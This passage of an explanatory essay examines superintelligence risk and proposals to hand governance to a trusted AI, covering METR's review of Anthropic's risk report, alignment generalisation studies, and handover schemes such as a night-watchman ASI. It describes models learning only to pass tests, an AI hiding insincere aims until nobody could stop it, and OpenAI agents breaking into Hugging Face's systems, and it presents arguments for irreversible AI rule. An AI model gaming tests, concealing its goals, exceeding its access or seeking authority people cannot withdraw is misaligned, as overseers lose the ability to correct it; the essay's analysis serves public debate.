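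Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can favour this because of concerns about jobs or misuse, not only extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

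### What real systems showed in 2026

Studies of existing models are better evidence than opinions, though those models are far weaker than a superintelligence. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

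METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. That is a poor long-term safeguard, because the industry is trying to make models more capable. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also came to think less of the company's monitoring after seeing material that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

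Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI won't learn the aims its makers intend looks too strong if good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to very different ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. Advising someone else is quite different from resisting temptation oneself, yet the models' rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

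When researchers in the same study trained models directly on cases resembling the test, the models scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits, apparently because they had only learned to pass the test. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow circumstances.

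These findings count against both extremes. Training can give a model something broader than a list of memorised answers, which is hard to explain if the most pessimistic account is right. But training also fails often enough that no developer can assume it has worked. Researchers can only simulate the most important new situation, in which a model could really take power. A sufficiently clever model might notice the simulation and behave well until it ended.

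Failures have already happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It came nowhere near threatening humanity, but it weakens the argument that AI systems will do only what their developers want.

### Who has to prove what

With the evidence this uncertain, a lot depends on whether critics must show that superintelligence would be disastrous before development stops, or builders must show that it would be safe before development continues.

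In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that those who want to build AGI must show that they can manage the risks. He relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off precautions. He doesn't think this principle forbids AGI.

His reasons come from biology. General intelligence may not be the excellent survival strategy people assume it is. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years and has already invented nuclear weapons and ways to engineer diseases, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without endangering themselves. The animals that survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs tended to be small, unfussy about food and able to shelter underground or in water, and nobody has found that intelligence helped. Among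 mammals, species with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they breed slowly.

Some of this comparison is unfair to people, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species that replaced one another over time, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. The cyanobacteria Klotz admires may also be a counterexample to his suggestion that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the organisms that use it. They added oxygen to the air, which probably poisoned much of the life around them and may have helped to freeze the planet. Klotz accepts that his evidence is only suggestive and that machines may differ from animals.

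Most of the debate about extinction concerns AI with bad aims. Klotz's most useful idea is that even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous, because the ability to change the world tends to exceed the ability to predict the results. For example, a kind AI might release a vaccine that spreads from person to person, and only later discover that it mutates. A superintelligence might also be better at prediction, but that wouldn't necessarily make it safer. People predict better than chimpanzees do, but they can also do far more damage, with weapons such as hydrogen bombs.

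The natural answer to Klotz is that doing nothing also carries risk. Horseshoe crabs cannot deflect an asteroid, but a superintelligence might be able to, and it might also stop a pandemic. Without one, people alive today would lose the extra years of life that Bostrom hopes for. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that if every option carries some risk of serious harm, a strict precautionary principle forbids all of them, including waiting.

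Klotz calls the point about preventing extinction the most compelling objection to his view. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that people seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them. Sunstein's objection defeats any rule based on only one side, but it doesn't make the two sides equal. Large asteroids arrive millions of years apart, and people are already learning to deflect smaller ones without superintelligence. A new pandemic is a much more urgent danger, but narrower AI could help with it.

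Society already requires developers of less dangerous technologies to show that they are safe, even though some patients die while regulators wait for drug trial results. The US nuclear regulator aims for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about a 0.1% chance per decade for each reactor. Hubinger, who works for a frontier AI developer, estimates a chance at least a hundred times higher that AI will kill everyone.

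No developer could prove that a superintelligence was perfectly safe, and demanding such proof would be unreasonable. A developer could meet a lower standard by showing that its alignment training holds up in situations the model has never encountered, and that its tests would catch a model that was hiding something. METR found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate even for models still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the company has not yet met this lower standard.

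## Why do some people want a trustworthy AI to take charge?

Some people want a trustworthy AI to take charge because they expect it to govern better than people do, and because an authority nobody could defeat might end the race between rival powers. Their argument applies only if alignment has succeeded, and no developer has yet shown that it has.

The case for giving AI much of the work of government is strong, but the case for giving it authority that people can never take back is much weaker, even leaving aside objections about freedom or consent.

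### Government as a service

The best-known defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander. According to Parekh, Alexander finds it plausible that putting aligned AIs in positions of control would serve human interests best.

The essay treats the state as a service provider whose work may be automated like any other. People pay taxes in return for courts, roads, pensions and protection. If human officials take nine months to decide a woman's disability pension claim and get one case in ten wrong, while an AI takes a minute and gets one in a thousand wrong, she has little reason to insist on a human.

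This is persuasive for a lot of what states do. But a state also decides which services to provide and who pays for them, and efficiency doesn't settle whether pensioners or schoolchildren should get the next billion pounds. The comparison also doesn't justify a permanent handover. If government is a service, people should be able to change the provider, just as a town that pays a company to collect its rubbish can hire a different one next year.

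### Alexander's five arrangements

Alexander lists five ways of giving AI control, each named after a familiar kind of authority. The table gives the simplest version of each.

| Arrangement | What the AI decides | What people keep | Whether people can withdraw the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether a government has broken the state's basic principles | Ordinary politics within those principles | Not by an ordinary vote |
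| President Claude | What the executive does from day to day | Elections, a legislature and courts | Yes, by voting it out or impeaching it |
| Parliament of Angels | Laws, which many AIs debate and vote on | A say in which AIs sit there | Yes, while they can still replace the members |
| Night Watchman | When to use force to keep the peace | Everything else | Only by a procedure agreed in advance |
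| God | Everything | Whatever the AI leaves to them | Only if the AI agrees |

"Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. For decades the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular state. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and returned power to civilians each time. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave people to govern themselves until they crossed a line, then step in. Turkish civilians eventually brought the army under control, partly by putting officers on trial, but people could hardly do that to a superintelligence that resisted.

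The number of decisions an AI makes is a poor measure of how much power people have lost. President Claude would make far more decisions in a week than a night watchman, but it would leave office if it lost an election, so it would not be an AI ruler in the strict sense.

Teslo thinks Alexander seems to favour the "God" arrangement, in which people ask the AI to organise the world as it sees fit. Alexander's condition is that we first "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Some people in the industry imagine the result as something like Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a rich civilisation and humans live well in their care.

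### Better decisions

The Anthropic employees who favour handing authority to a trustworthy AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and automated cars would kill 20. These employees argue that anyone who wants to keep humans driving has to explain why human control is worth 80 lives a year. They apply the same reasoning to hospitals, courts and government cabinets.

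In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues for handing decisions to AI. The blogger expects AI to have three advantages over people. It could be more virtuous, because developers can build it with moral aims, while evolution had none. It could be more intelligent. It could also respond in time to threats that develop too quickly for a cabinet to meet. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think Claude is coherent enough to be president yet, but would probably prefer its decisions to those of most presidents if it were. Voters in a representative democracy already hand most decisions to somebody else, so on this view, handing them to AI would extend a familiar practice.

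The comparison with cars works because everyone agrees that crashes are bad and a city can count them. Governments rarely have such a measure for their decisions. Raising the speed limit, for example, saves drivers time but causes some deaths, and counting the hours and the deaths doesn't show whether the government chose well.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the stakes are enormous, and compares three futures. In the best one, the world follows the correct moral values. In the second, it follows a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if people stay in control, nobody directs the world by any moral view. He guesses that the second future is worth less than a tenth as much as the first, and the third less than a tenth as much as the second.

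Human control would then achieve less than 1% of what is possible. On these numbers, a handover with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one would be better than guaranteed human control. That result is a reason to be suspicious of the numbers, which are guesses about value that no experiment could check. The comparison also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If the handover also had a 2% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, its average value would fall to zero.

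### One authority instead of many rivals

Alignment alone would not bring peace, because aligned AIs could obey owners who hate each other. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first owner to attack would probably win, by hiding while their AI rapidly improved itself and developed better weapons. Each owner would therefore have a reason to attack first.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many groups control such AIs. If 20 groups do, and each independently has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack is about 18% in the first year and 87% over ten years. A single authority strong enough to stop every attack would remove this danger, so even people who dislike the idea of an AI ruler have reason to take the argument seriously.

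However, somebody has to create that authority. If one country tries to do so alone, its rivals may attack before it finishes. The essay predicts that the first groups with such AIs will move against the others before the technology spreads, which would be one of the most dangerous moments in history.

The argument also conflicts with the idea of government as a service, which supports only an authority that people can replace. To end the race, the authority must be very hard to remove, because a peacekeeper that any one country could switch off couldn't protect anyone from that country.

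*AI 2040*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes a more peaceful route to handover. Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. In the plan, the US government realises in the late 2020s, as an intelligence explosion approaches, that it has no control over events while the race continues, so it seeks an agreement.

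Handover would therefore follow a deal between governments, rather than one company or country winning the race. This is an advantage because governments that have stopped racing can spend years testing an AI before they give it authority, and can negotiate its powers while they still have some power themselves. A government that is three months ahead of an enemy might hand over to whatever system it had, because waiting would seem more dangerous. But even the best agreement between governments can't show that the AI they eventually choose is trustworthy.

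### What people would want if they knew more

An AI ruler would need a goal. In 2004, long before he called for a halt to superintelligence, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew and understood more.

In the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", "volition" means what a person really wants, which may differ from what they ask for. A patient with a cold may ask for antibiotics but wouldn't want them if he knew they don't work on viruses. "Extrapolated" means the AI works out how a person's wishes would change if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the person they hope to be. "Coherent" means the AI combines the results for all of humanity and acts where they agree.

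The main attraction is that the AI would not preserve the moral mistakes of its time. If people in 1700 had built a machine to enforce their values forever, it might still be protecting slavery. A machine built to follow the values those people would have held after learning and reflecting more might have abolished slavery early.

Bentham's Bulldog wants to avoid the same danger but would go further than Yudkowsky, whose proposal still bases the AI's aims on what people would want. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are moral truths, the AI should act on them, and that people might refuse to do so even after learning what they are.

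Zhou denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition to hand over to an AI. He sees each person and each group as a coalition of competing wills, and argues that no settlement could let all of them win. He concludes that a permanent peace would leave some of them losing forever, and that the losers would be right to reject it.

As an example of the problem for groups, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must decide what to do with a valley, and each has thought about it as carefully as possible.

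| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Forest | Farm | Town |
| Ben | Farm | Town | Forest |
| Carla | Town | Forest | Farm |

Two of the three prefer the forest to the farm, two prefer the farm to the town, and two prefer the town to the forest. Whatever the AI chooses, a majority would prefer something else. More information wouldn't necessarily help, because nobody has made a mistake.

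A defender can answer that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and leave the valley alone. That rule is reasonable, but under it the AI could do little about the disputes for which people most need a government. Zhou's objection is therefore stronger against an AI that decides everything than against one that only prevents disasters almost nobody wants.

### Confirming benevolence in advance

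An AI could be benevolent without giving people good grounds to believe it. Whoever hands over power has to know that alignment has succeeded, so assuming it has isn't enough. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine whether it has.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions to AIs only if there were strong evidence that they weren't scheming. The AIs would also have to be excellent at moral philosophy, much more intelligent than people, stable in their preferences and willing to revise their values. They would first need to have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company, and then spent a period making major decisions with people.

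A good record is useful evidence against ordinary incompetence. If an AI makes 3,000 similar decisions without a serious mistake, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below one in 1,000. But a good record is little help in judging whether an AI is waiting for power. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that an AI is sincere, and that an insincere one would behave perfectly until nobody could stop it. Ten years of perfect behaviour should leave their estimate at 90%, because both kinds would behave the same way.

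A test of the AI's internal workings that caught half of all insincere systems would do better. Passing it would raise the 90% to about 95%. Passing ten such tests would make the AI's sincerity nearly certain if the tests were independent, but an AI that can fool one of them can probably fool others like it.

Two of the conditions are also in tension. Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI that changes its values when it meets better arguments, so the values tested in 2035 might not be the ones the AI holds in 2050. He answers that the values should change only for good reasons. But after a full handover, people who thought the reasons were bad could do nothing about the change.

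People need to be more confident that an AI is good if they can't reverse the decision to put it in charge. Suppose a permanent handover is worth 100 if the AI is good and −100 if it is bad. A reversible handover is worth slightly less if the AI is good, say 95, because people sometimes interfere when they shouldn't, but only −10 if the AI is bad, because they remove it. With these invented numbers, the permanent handover is better only if people are more than about 95% sure that the AI is good. By keeping the power to remove the AI, they could get most of the benefit at much lower risk.

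### Giving instructions to a much greater mind

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has compared aligning a superintelligence with humans to aligning humans with ants. Ants might want more sugar and fewer anteaters. A person who wanted to serve them could provide both, but would get no guidance from them on whether to build a hospital on top of the nest or alter ants to live for 50 years, because ants can't conceive of such things.

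People are much better placed than ants because they can describe what they value, and an AI trained on their writing may understand them very well. But understanding people's wishes helps only if they have wishes about the matter. A superintelligence might have to decide whether to create billions of conscious digital minds, which most people have never thought about.

Philosophers disagree about such questions. Bentham's Bulldog describes two theories about the value of a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose an AI must choose between 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each and one billion people with a welfare of 50 each. Under totalism, the larger population is better, by 100 billion to 50 billion. Under a critical-level theory with the level set at 2, the smaller population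 scores 48 billion and the larger one scores −100 billion, which is worse than an empty world.

Telling an AI to "do what is good" would leave this choice to the machine, as would asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The second request avoids the difficulty of finding the right words, but the outcome then depends entirely on what the AI's training made it care about.

### A night watchman asked to prevent war

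A narrow task might avoid most of these problems. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an AI alignment researcher, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose only job is to keep world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, in which government does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The United States and China might build the system together under a treaty.

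Suppose Russia prepares to invade Poland. The watchman sees the preparations and tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without hurting anybody. Few people outside the Russian army would object to this.

But to prevent attacks, the watchman has to detect them in advance. Satellites can spot tanks, but someone could make a deadly virus in a small laboratory, so the watchman needs to know what happens in laboratories too. Under the proposal, surveillance would intrude as little as possible, and the watchman would presumably judge how much intrusion is necessary.

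A rival superintelligence could defeat the watchman, so besides stopping invasions, the watchman must also block the training of such systems or inspect them closely. A country that wanted a more powerful AI for medical research would need the watchman's permission. To avoid holding everyone back forever, the watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow others to build stronger systems. It might fund this by taking part in the world economy.

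All these powers follow from the original task. The proposal then adds duties that don't:

- The watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early.
- It would prevent permanent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power.
- It would forbid underhanded negotiating tactics, such as extortion.

To carry these out, the AI would have to judge which governments had become permanent dictatorships and which diplomatic threats went too far. These are political judgements, and countries disagree about them today.

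The mandate would grow even without the extra duties. Suppose a country builds a dam and keeps most of a river for itself. The country downstream might once have threatened to bomb the dam, and the two would have negotiated. Now the watchman forbids the bombing, so the upstream country has less reason to negotiate. If the watchman does nothing more, it is protecting the dam while farms downstream dry out. If it orders the upstream country to release water, it has started to divide up rivers. Either way, it affects who gets the water. More generally, a reader of the proposal pointed out that the possibility of war shapes how countries bargain, so if war is banned, it matters a great deal what replaces it as the last resort.

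The proposal cites the US Constitution as an example of rival states agreeing on a compromise, but the Constitution also shows how a mandate grows. It gave Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered a farmer who grew extra wheat to use on his own farm. The judges reasoned that if many farmers did the same, the national price of wheat would change. A watchman could apply the same reasoning to almost anything that might eventually lead to a war.

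The proposal includes some safeguards. One AI could decide what to do, another could check that the action was within the mandate, and a third could carry it out. A panel of people could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could predict what such a panel would decide. The panel is safer, because a watchman that predicts the panel's answer is interpreting its own powers.

People could change or retire the watchman only if the world's major powers all agreed. If there were five such powers, each independently 70% likely to agree, the chance of all five agreeing would be 17%. The power that gained most from the existing rules would be the least likely to agree. But if the watchman were easy to retire, one angry government might be able to end the peace.

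The night watchman is still the most attractive of the five arrangements for someone who worries mainly about war. It would leave schools, taxes and most laws to people, at least at first. But it must always be stronger than everyone else, so it would be a singleton from the start.

### Taking control back

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had the legal authority and working controls they needed, but little training in flying by hand at that altitude. They stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

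A government could lose its skills in the same way. Suppose officials work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. Twenty years after an AI takes over the national budget, half of the officials who used to write it will have retired, and after 40 years all of them will have. The finance ministry's staff might still review the AI's work, but people learn to judge a budget partly by writing one, so the reviews could become worthless without anyone noticing.

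This problem would be worse if the AI governed well, because nothing would reveal what people had forgotten, and training thousands of them for work they never did would seem wasteful. A country could keep the skills alive by having people run one province without AI each year. But if the handoverists are right about AI's abilities, that province would be governed worse than the others, and its residents would complain.

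If the AI stays benevolent, it might return power when people ask for it, and might even help them relearn how to use it. But people would most need to take power back if the AI had stopped being benevolent, and then they couldn't rely on its help.

A time limit would offer better protection than a promise. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the army can't continue indefinitely without new approval from elected politicians. An AI's authority could similarly expire unless people renewed it. That would work only if the AI lost control of the army, the power stations and the data centres on the day its authority ended, and enough people still knew how to run them.

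## What would people lose under a benevolent AI ruler?

People would lose the power to refuse a benevolent AI ruler's decisions and correct its mistakes, though they might be healthier, richer and safer. They might also lose some of what makes their lives feel like their own. Several objections to such a ruler therefore apply even if alignment succeeds and the AI governs extremely well.

Sigal Samuel introduces some of these losses in *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025), an essay for Vox, with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about a legal question. To prove that God was on his side, he made a tree uproot itself and a stream run backwards. Then a voice from heaven announced that he was right. Rabbi Yoshua answered that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overruled Eliezer. In the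 story, God smiled and admitted that his children had defeated him.

The sages thought it was people's job to decide the law, even if heaven knew the answer. They did not claim that the voice was mistaken.

Suppose a country has 1,000 donated livers a year and 1,500 patients who need one. A committee of doctors chooses the recipients, who live another 10 years on average. An AI that better predicted who would do well could raise the average to 12 years, so each year's livers would give patients 2,000 more years of life. The AI also takes no bribes and has no favourites. In one version of this example, parliament authorises the AI and can replace it, while in the other, an AI ruler allocates the livers and nobody can overrule it.

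### Freedom under a kind master

To the ancient Romans, a slave whose master never gave an order was still a slave, because the master could start giving orders the next day. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built his modern theory of freedom as non-domination on this idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere with it at will, even if it never does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it.

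Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers can speak, but only with the employer's permission, so they are not free. In an earlier paper, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

In Pettit's view, people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if their protection from each other isn't absolute. However considerate an AI ruler was, people would still have good reason to fear it or defer to it.

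The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives another example. An empire mostly leaves a colony alone. The colony then wins its independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom meant only being left alone, independence would have made the colonists less free, which most people find hard to believe. Similarly, people could have fewer rules under an AI ruler than under a parliament and still be less free.

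People under a benevolent AI ruler would have no way to appeal its decisions. A patient who got a liver from it would be lucky to have that ruler, because she could not have appealed if it had refused her. The same would be true if a committee of doctors that answered to nobody made the decision, so the objection isn't only about machines.

Some philosophers reply that non-domination just means being safe from interference. If they are right, an AI that was certain to behave well might leave people freer than an elected government would, because elected governments sometimes mistreat people. Pettit and his allies answer that the way to free a slave is to make the master "less of a master", not to improve his character.

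That answer is convincing about human masters, whose moods change, but less obviously right about a machine that could not break its own rules. The encyclopedia describes two views of what makes power arbitrary. On the first, power is acceptable if rules that everyone knows reliably control it, so an AI bound by published rules might qualify. On the second, the people affected must control the power themselves, so an AI ruler could never qualify, because by definition nobody can overrule it.

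The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, thinks the main evil is being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can be inferior to one another in this sense. If so, obeying an AI might be less degrading than obeying a king. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to "alien power" can be objectionable too. Pettit's theory also applies to non-human masters, since it requires only an agent that knows it can interfere, and a superintelligence capable of governing would surely know that it can.

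### Whether governing well gives a right to govern

A surgeon may know better than you do whether you need an operation, but still needs your permission to operate. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because they know best. Even if an AI would govern better than people, that wouldn't by itself explain why people must obey it.

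Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after handing power to an AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to doing so. Zhou writes, "I do not consent." The technology ethicist Tristan Harris, quoted by Chris Goswami in *Premier Christianity*, objects that nobody consented to "half a dozen people" making world-changing decisions for everyone else.

But consent is a demanding standard, because hardly anyone has consented to the government they were born under. The best defence of an AI ruler on this point uses a theory from the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following its orders, rather than their own judgement, helps people act better on the reasons they already have. The liver AI seems to pass this test, because doctors already have good reason to save as many years of life as they can,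 and they would save more by following the AI.

But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious case. Supporters and opponents of handover disagree about whether choosing a society's laws is another.

An AI ruler approved by referendum would have a better claim to govern than one a company switched on without a vote, but that claim would weaken over time. If the voting age were 18, 40 years later nobody under 58 would have had a vote, and nobody of any age could repeal the result. People who dislike an ordinary government can try to vote it out or move abroad, but as Samuel notes, they would have nowhere to go if an AI ruled the whole world.

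When Samuel interviewed him, Yudkowsky suggested using what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew as a substitute for real votes. He opposes building superintelligence with present methods but wants one eventually, partly so that humanity can settle other solar systems before the sun dies in about five billion years. Samuel asked if he would let a superintelligence decide whether to drop a bomb. He was "broadly okay" with that if, knowing what the AI knew, "80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent" in wanting it.

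The 80 percent would not actually have agreed to anything. If a shop charged you for a coat because you would have bought it had you known more about coats, you would want your money back. Samuel also worries about the minority, which could be 1.6 billion people. Constitutions protect minorities with rights that a majority can't easily override. Developers could build similar rights into an AI, but the developers would be the ones who chose them.

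Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI might destroy a laboratory in North Korea without telling anyone. This "silent divine intervention" would spare people from having to choose whether to listen to an AI that knew better, but it would also prevent them from objecting. For example, a family can't appeal an AI's decision to refuse their father a liver if they think he was just unlucky.

### When no answer is best

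The case for an AI ruler often assumes that political questions have correct answers and that a more intelligent mind would find more of them. According to The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, people discussing alignment tend to forget "just how plural and contested" human values are. Some things people value may not be comparable on a single scale, in which case there may be no best answer for the AI to find.

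Suppose one liver is available, and the AI predicts perfectly what would happen to each of three patients.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Chance of dying this month without it | Years already waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 30 | 10% | 0 |
| Ewa | 12 | 90% | 1 |
| Farid | 20 | 30% | 4 |

Daniel would gain the most years of life from the liver, Ewa is in the most danger, and Farid has waited the longest. The AI could combine these facts into a score, but it would have to decide how much each one counts, and better predictions would not reveal the right weights. If only years of life matter, Daniel gets the liver. If each percentage point of danger also counts as 0.3 years of life, Ewa gets it, with 39 points to Daniel's 33 and Farid's 29. If danger is ignored and each year of waiting counts as five years of life, Farid gets it, with 40 points to Daniel's 30 and Ewa's 17.

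The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such cases "hard choices". Samuel's example is a woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother. A slightly nicer convent would not settle the matter, as it would if the two options were exactly equal. She has to decide which life to commit herself to, and no fact about the two lives determines the answer.

A defender of AI rule could reply that a committee of doctors can't find the right weights either. The AI could also rule out plainly bad choices, such as giving the liver to a patient who ranked behind the others on every measure. Joe Edelman, who co-leads the Meaning Alignment Institute, told Samuel that developers could train an AI to recognise hard choices and say "I don't know". Samuel wondered if such an AI would refuse to answer every important question. Chang thought it probably would, and said that this is what we want.

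"I don't know" can be a good answer from an adviser, but a ruler still has to decide who gets a donated liver. A liver keeps for only about half a day in ordinary cold storage, so people would need to decide beforehand how much weight to give each criterion. The AI could then apply those weights to each case far better than a committee. But if the AI also chose the weights, it would be taking sides in a dispute that its intelligence could not resolve. Zhou similarly writes that there is "no view from nowhere about humanity".

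### Choices that people make for themselves

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Samuel that he more or less agreed with his ancient namesake. He said human values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason, so "it is not an external truth. It is our truth." This goes further than Chang's view, which is compatible with moral truths that leave some choices open. When Samuel asked him about an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes, he replied, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty."

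Edelman thinks people are on Earth to "figure things out", so an AI that figured everything out for them would take away the meaning of life. Chang believes people become who they are by making hard choices, and she expects their skills and their sense of what is important to weaken if machines choose for them. Anthony Aguirre calls this an "existentialist risk", and it would remain even if AI never threatened anyone's existence.

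This objection is easy to exaggerate. In a country with 50 million voters, one person's vote almost never changes the result, and most people find more meaning in their families, friends and work than in politics. A patient who needs a liver cares more about surviving than about whether a human decides who gets it. An AI ruler could also let people make most of their own choices. The main loss would then be collective, because humanity would no longer decide what kind of world to live in.

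Samuel mentions an idea from the philosopher of religion John Hick that might help a defender of AI rule. Hick thought God deliberately keeps some distance from human affairs because otherwise people could not develop their own agency and character. A benevolent AI might also keep its distance and let people make mistakes as long as the results were not disastrous. This would preserve much of the meaning in their lives, but they would still depend on the AI's willingness to hold back, like the workers whose employer lets them talk about politics.

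AI could cause some of the other losses without ruling anyone. A doctor who had spent 20 years choosing liver recipients would lose that work to the AI even if parliament could replace the AI at any time. Teslo has found almost no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines had permanently replaced their labour. Retired people and children show that a life can be worthwhile without a job, but most of them are useful to somebody in other ways.

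Zhou worries that people are already losing their own voices. He is proud that Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 can often recognise him as the author of unpublished essays, because it means his way of writing is his own. But he now finds Claude's style in conference slides, videos and emails from supposedly serious people. Nobody forced them to write like that, so preventing an AI ruler would not be enough to preserve everything he values.

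### Religious objections

The Catholic Church has objected both to worshipping AI and to giving it responsibility that belongs to people. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, calls it idolatry to substitute a human artefact for God. It warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because AI can speak, or seem to. Because AI is "a pale reflection of humanity", the note says, people who worshipped it would be worshipping themselves and would become slaves to their own work.

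The Vatican also teaches in the note that only human beings can be morally responsible. If a careless doctor on the liver committee causes a death, the doctor can apologise, resign or face a court. An AI could explain its mistake and arrange compensation, but on this view it could not be guilty of anything. The best reply is that a more accurate AI would make fewer fatal mistakes. That seems a good reason to use the AI, but not to remove the people who are responsible for its decisions.

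Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. His August *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026) compared the pursuit of power and efficiency at people's expense to building a new Tower of Babel. He called it "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who remains invisible. He was talking about existing technology, and he told the legislators to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it.

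Leo was more specific in a speech on 30 October, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Report from the Vatican*. He said people must never delegate certain decisions, and that decisions affecting "human life, freedom and the use of force" must remain under informed and responsible human oversight. He also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions about the use of AI and obtain remedies for harm. Doctors could still use the liver AI under these rules if they supervised it properly, but an AI ruler would break the rules because nobody could supervise it.

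Some Jewish writers draw on the story of the heavenly voice. The Jerusalem Post contrasts AI with the oracle at Delphi, whose answers were so ambiguous that people had to interpret them. It argues that AI is becoming clear and accurate enough "to invite submission", which makes the sages' refusal to obey the voice more relevant. Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University similarly said people should not use AI to resolve rabbinic debates over religious law, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026).

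Some AI enthusiasts think AI will take God's place. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for developers, said "it displaces God". In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick responds with Plato's puzzle about whether things are good because God chooses them, or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject the choice because they think God and goodness are inseparable. The same can't be said of AI, since it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something bad. Kaebnick concludes that people should judge and regulate AI by an independent standard, even if it became godlike.

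A handoverist could accept this and still argue that the AI would recognise what is good more reliably than people do. But people could check this only by continuing to exercise their own moral judgement, and Chang expects them to lose the habit. The charge of idolatry will persuade few people who don't share the faith behind it, but Kaebnick's argument doesn't depend on religious belief.

### Mistakes that would last forever

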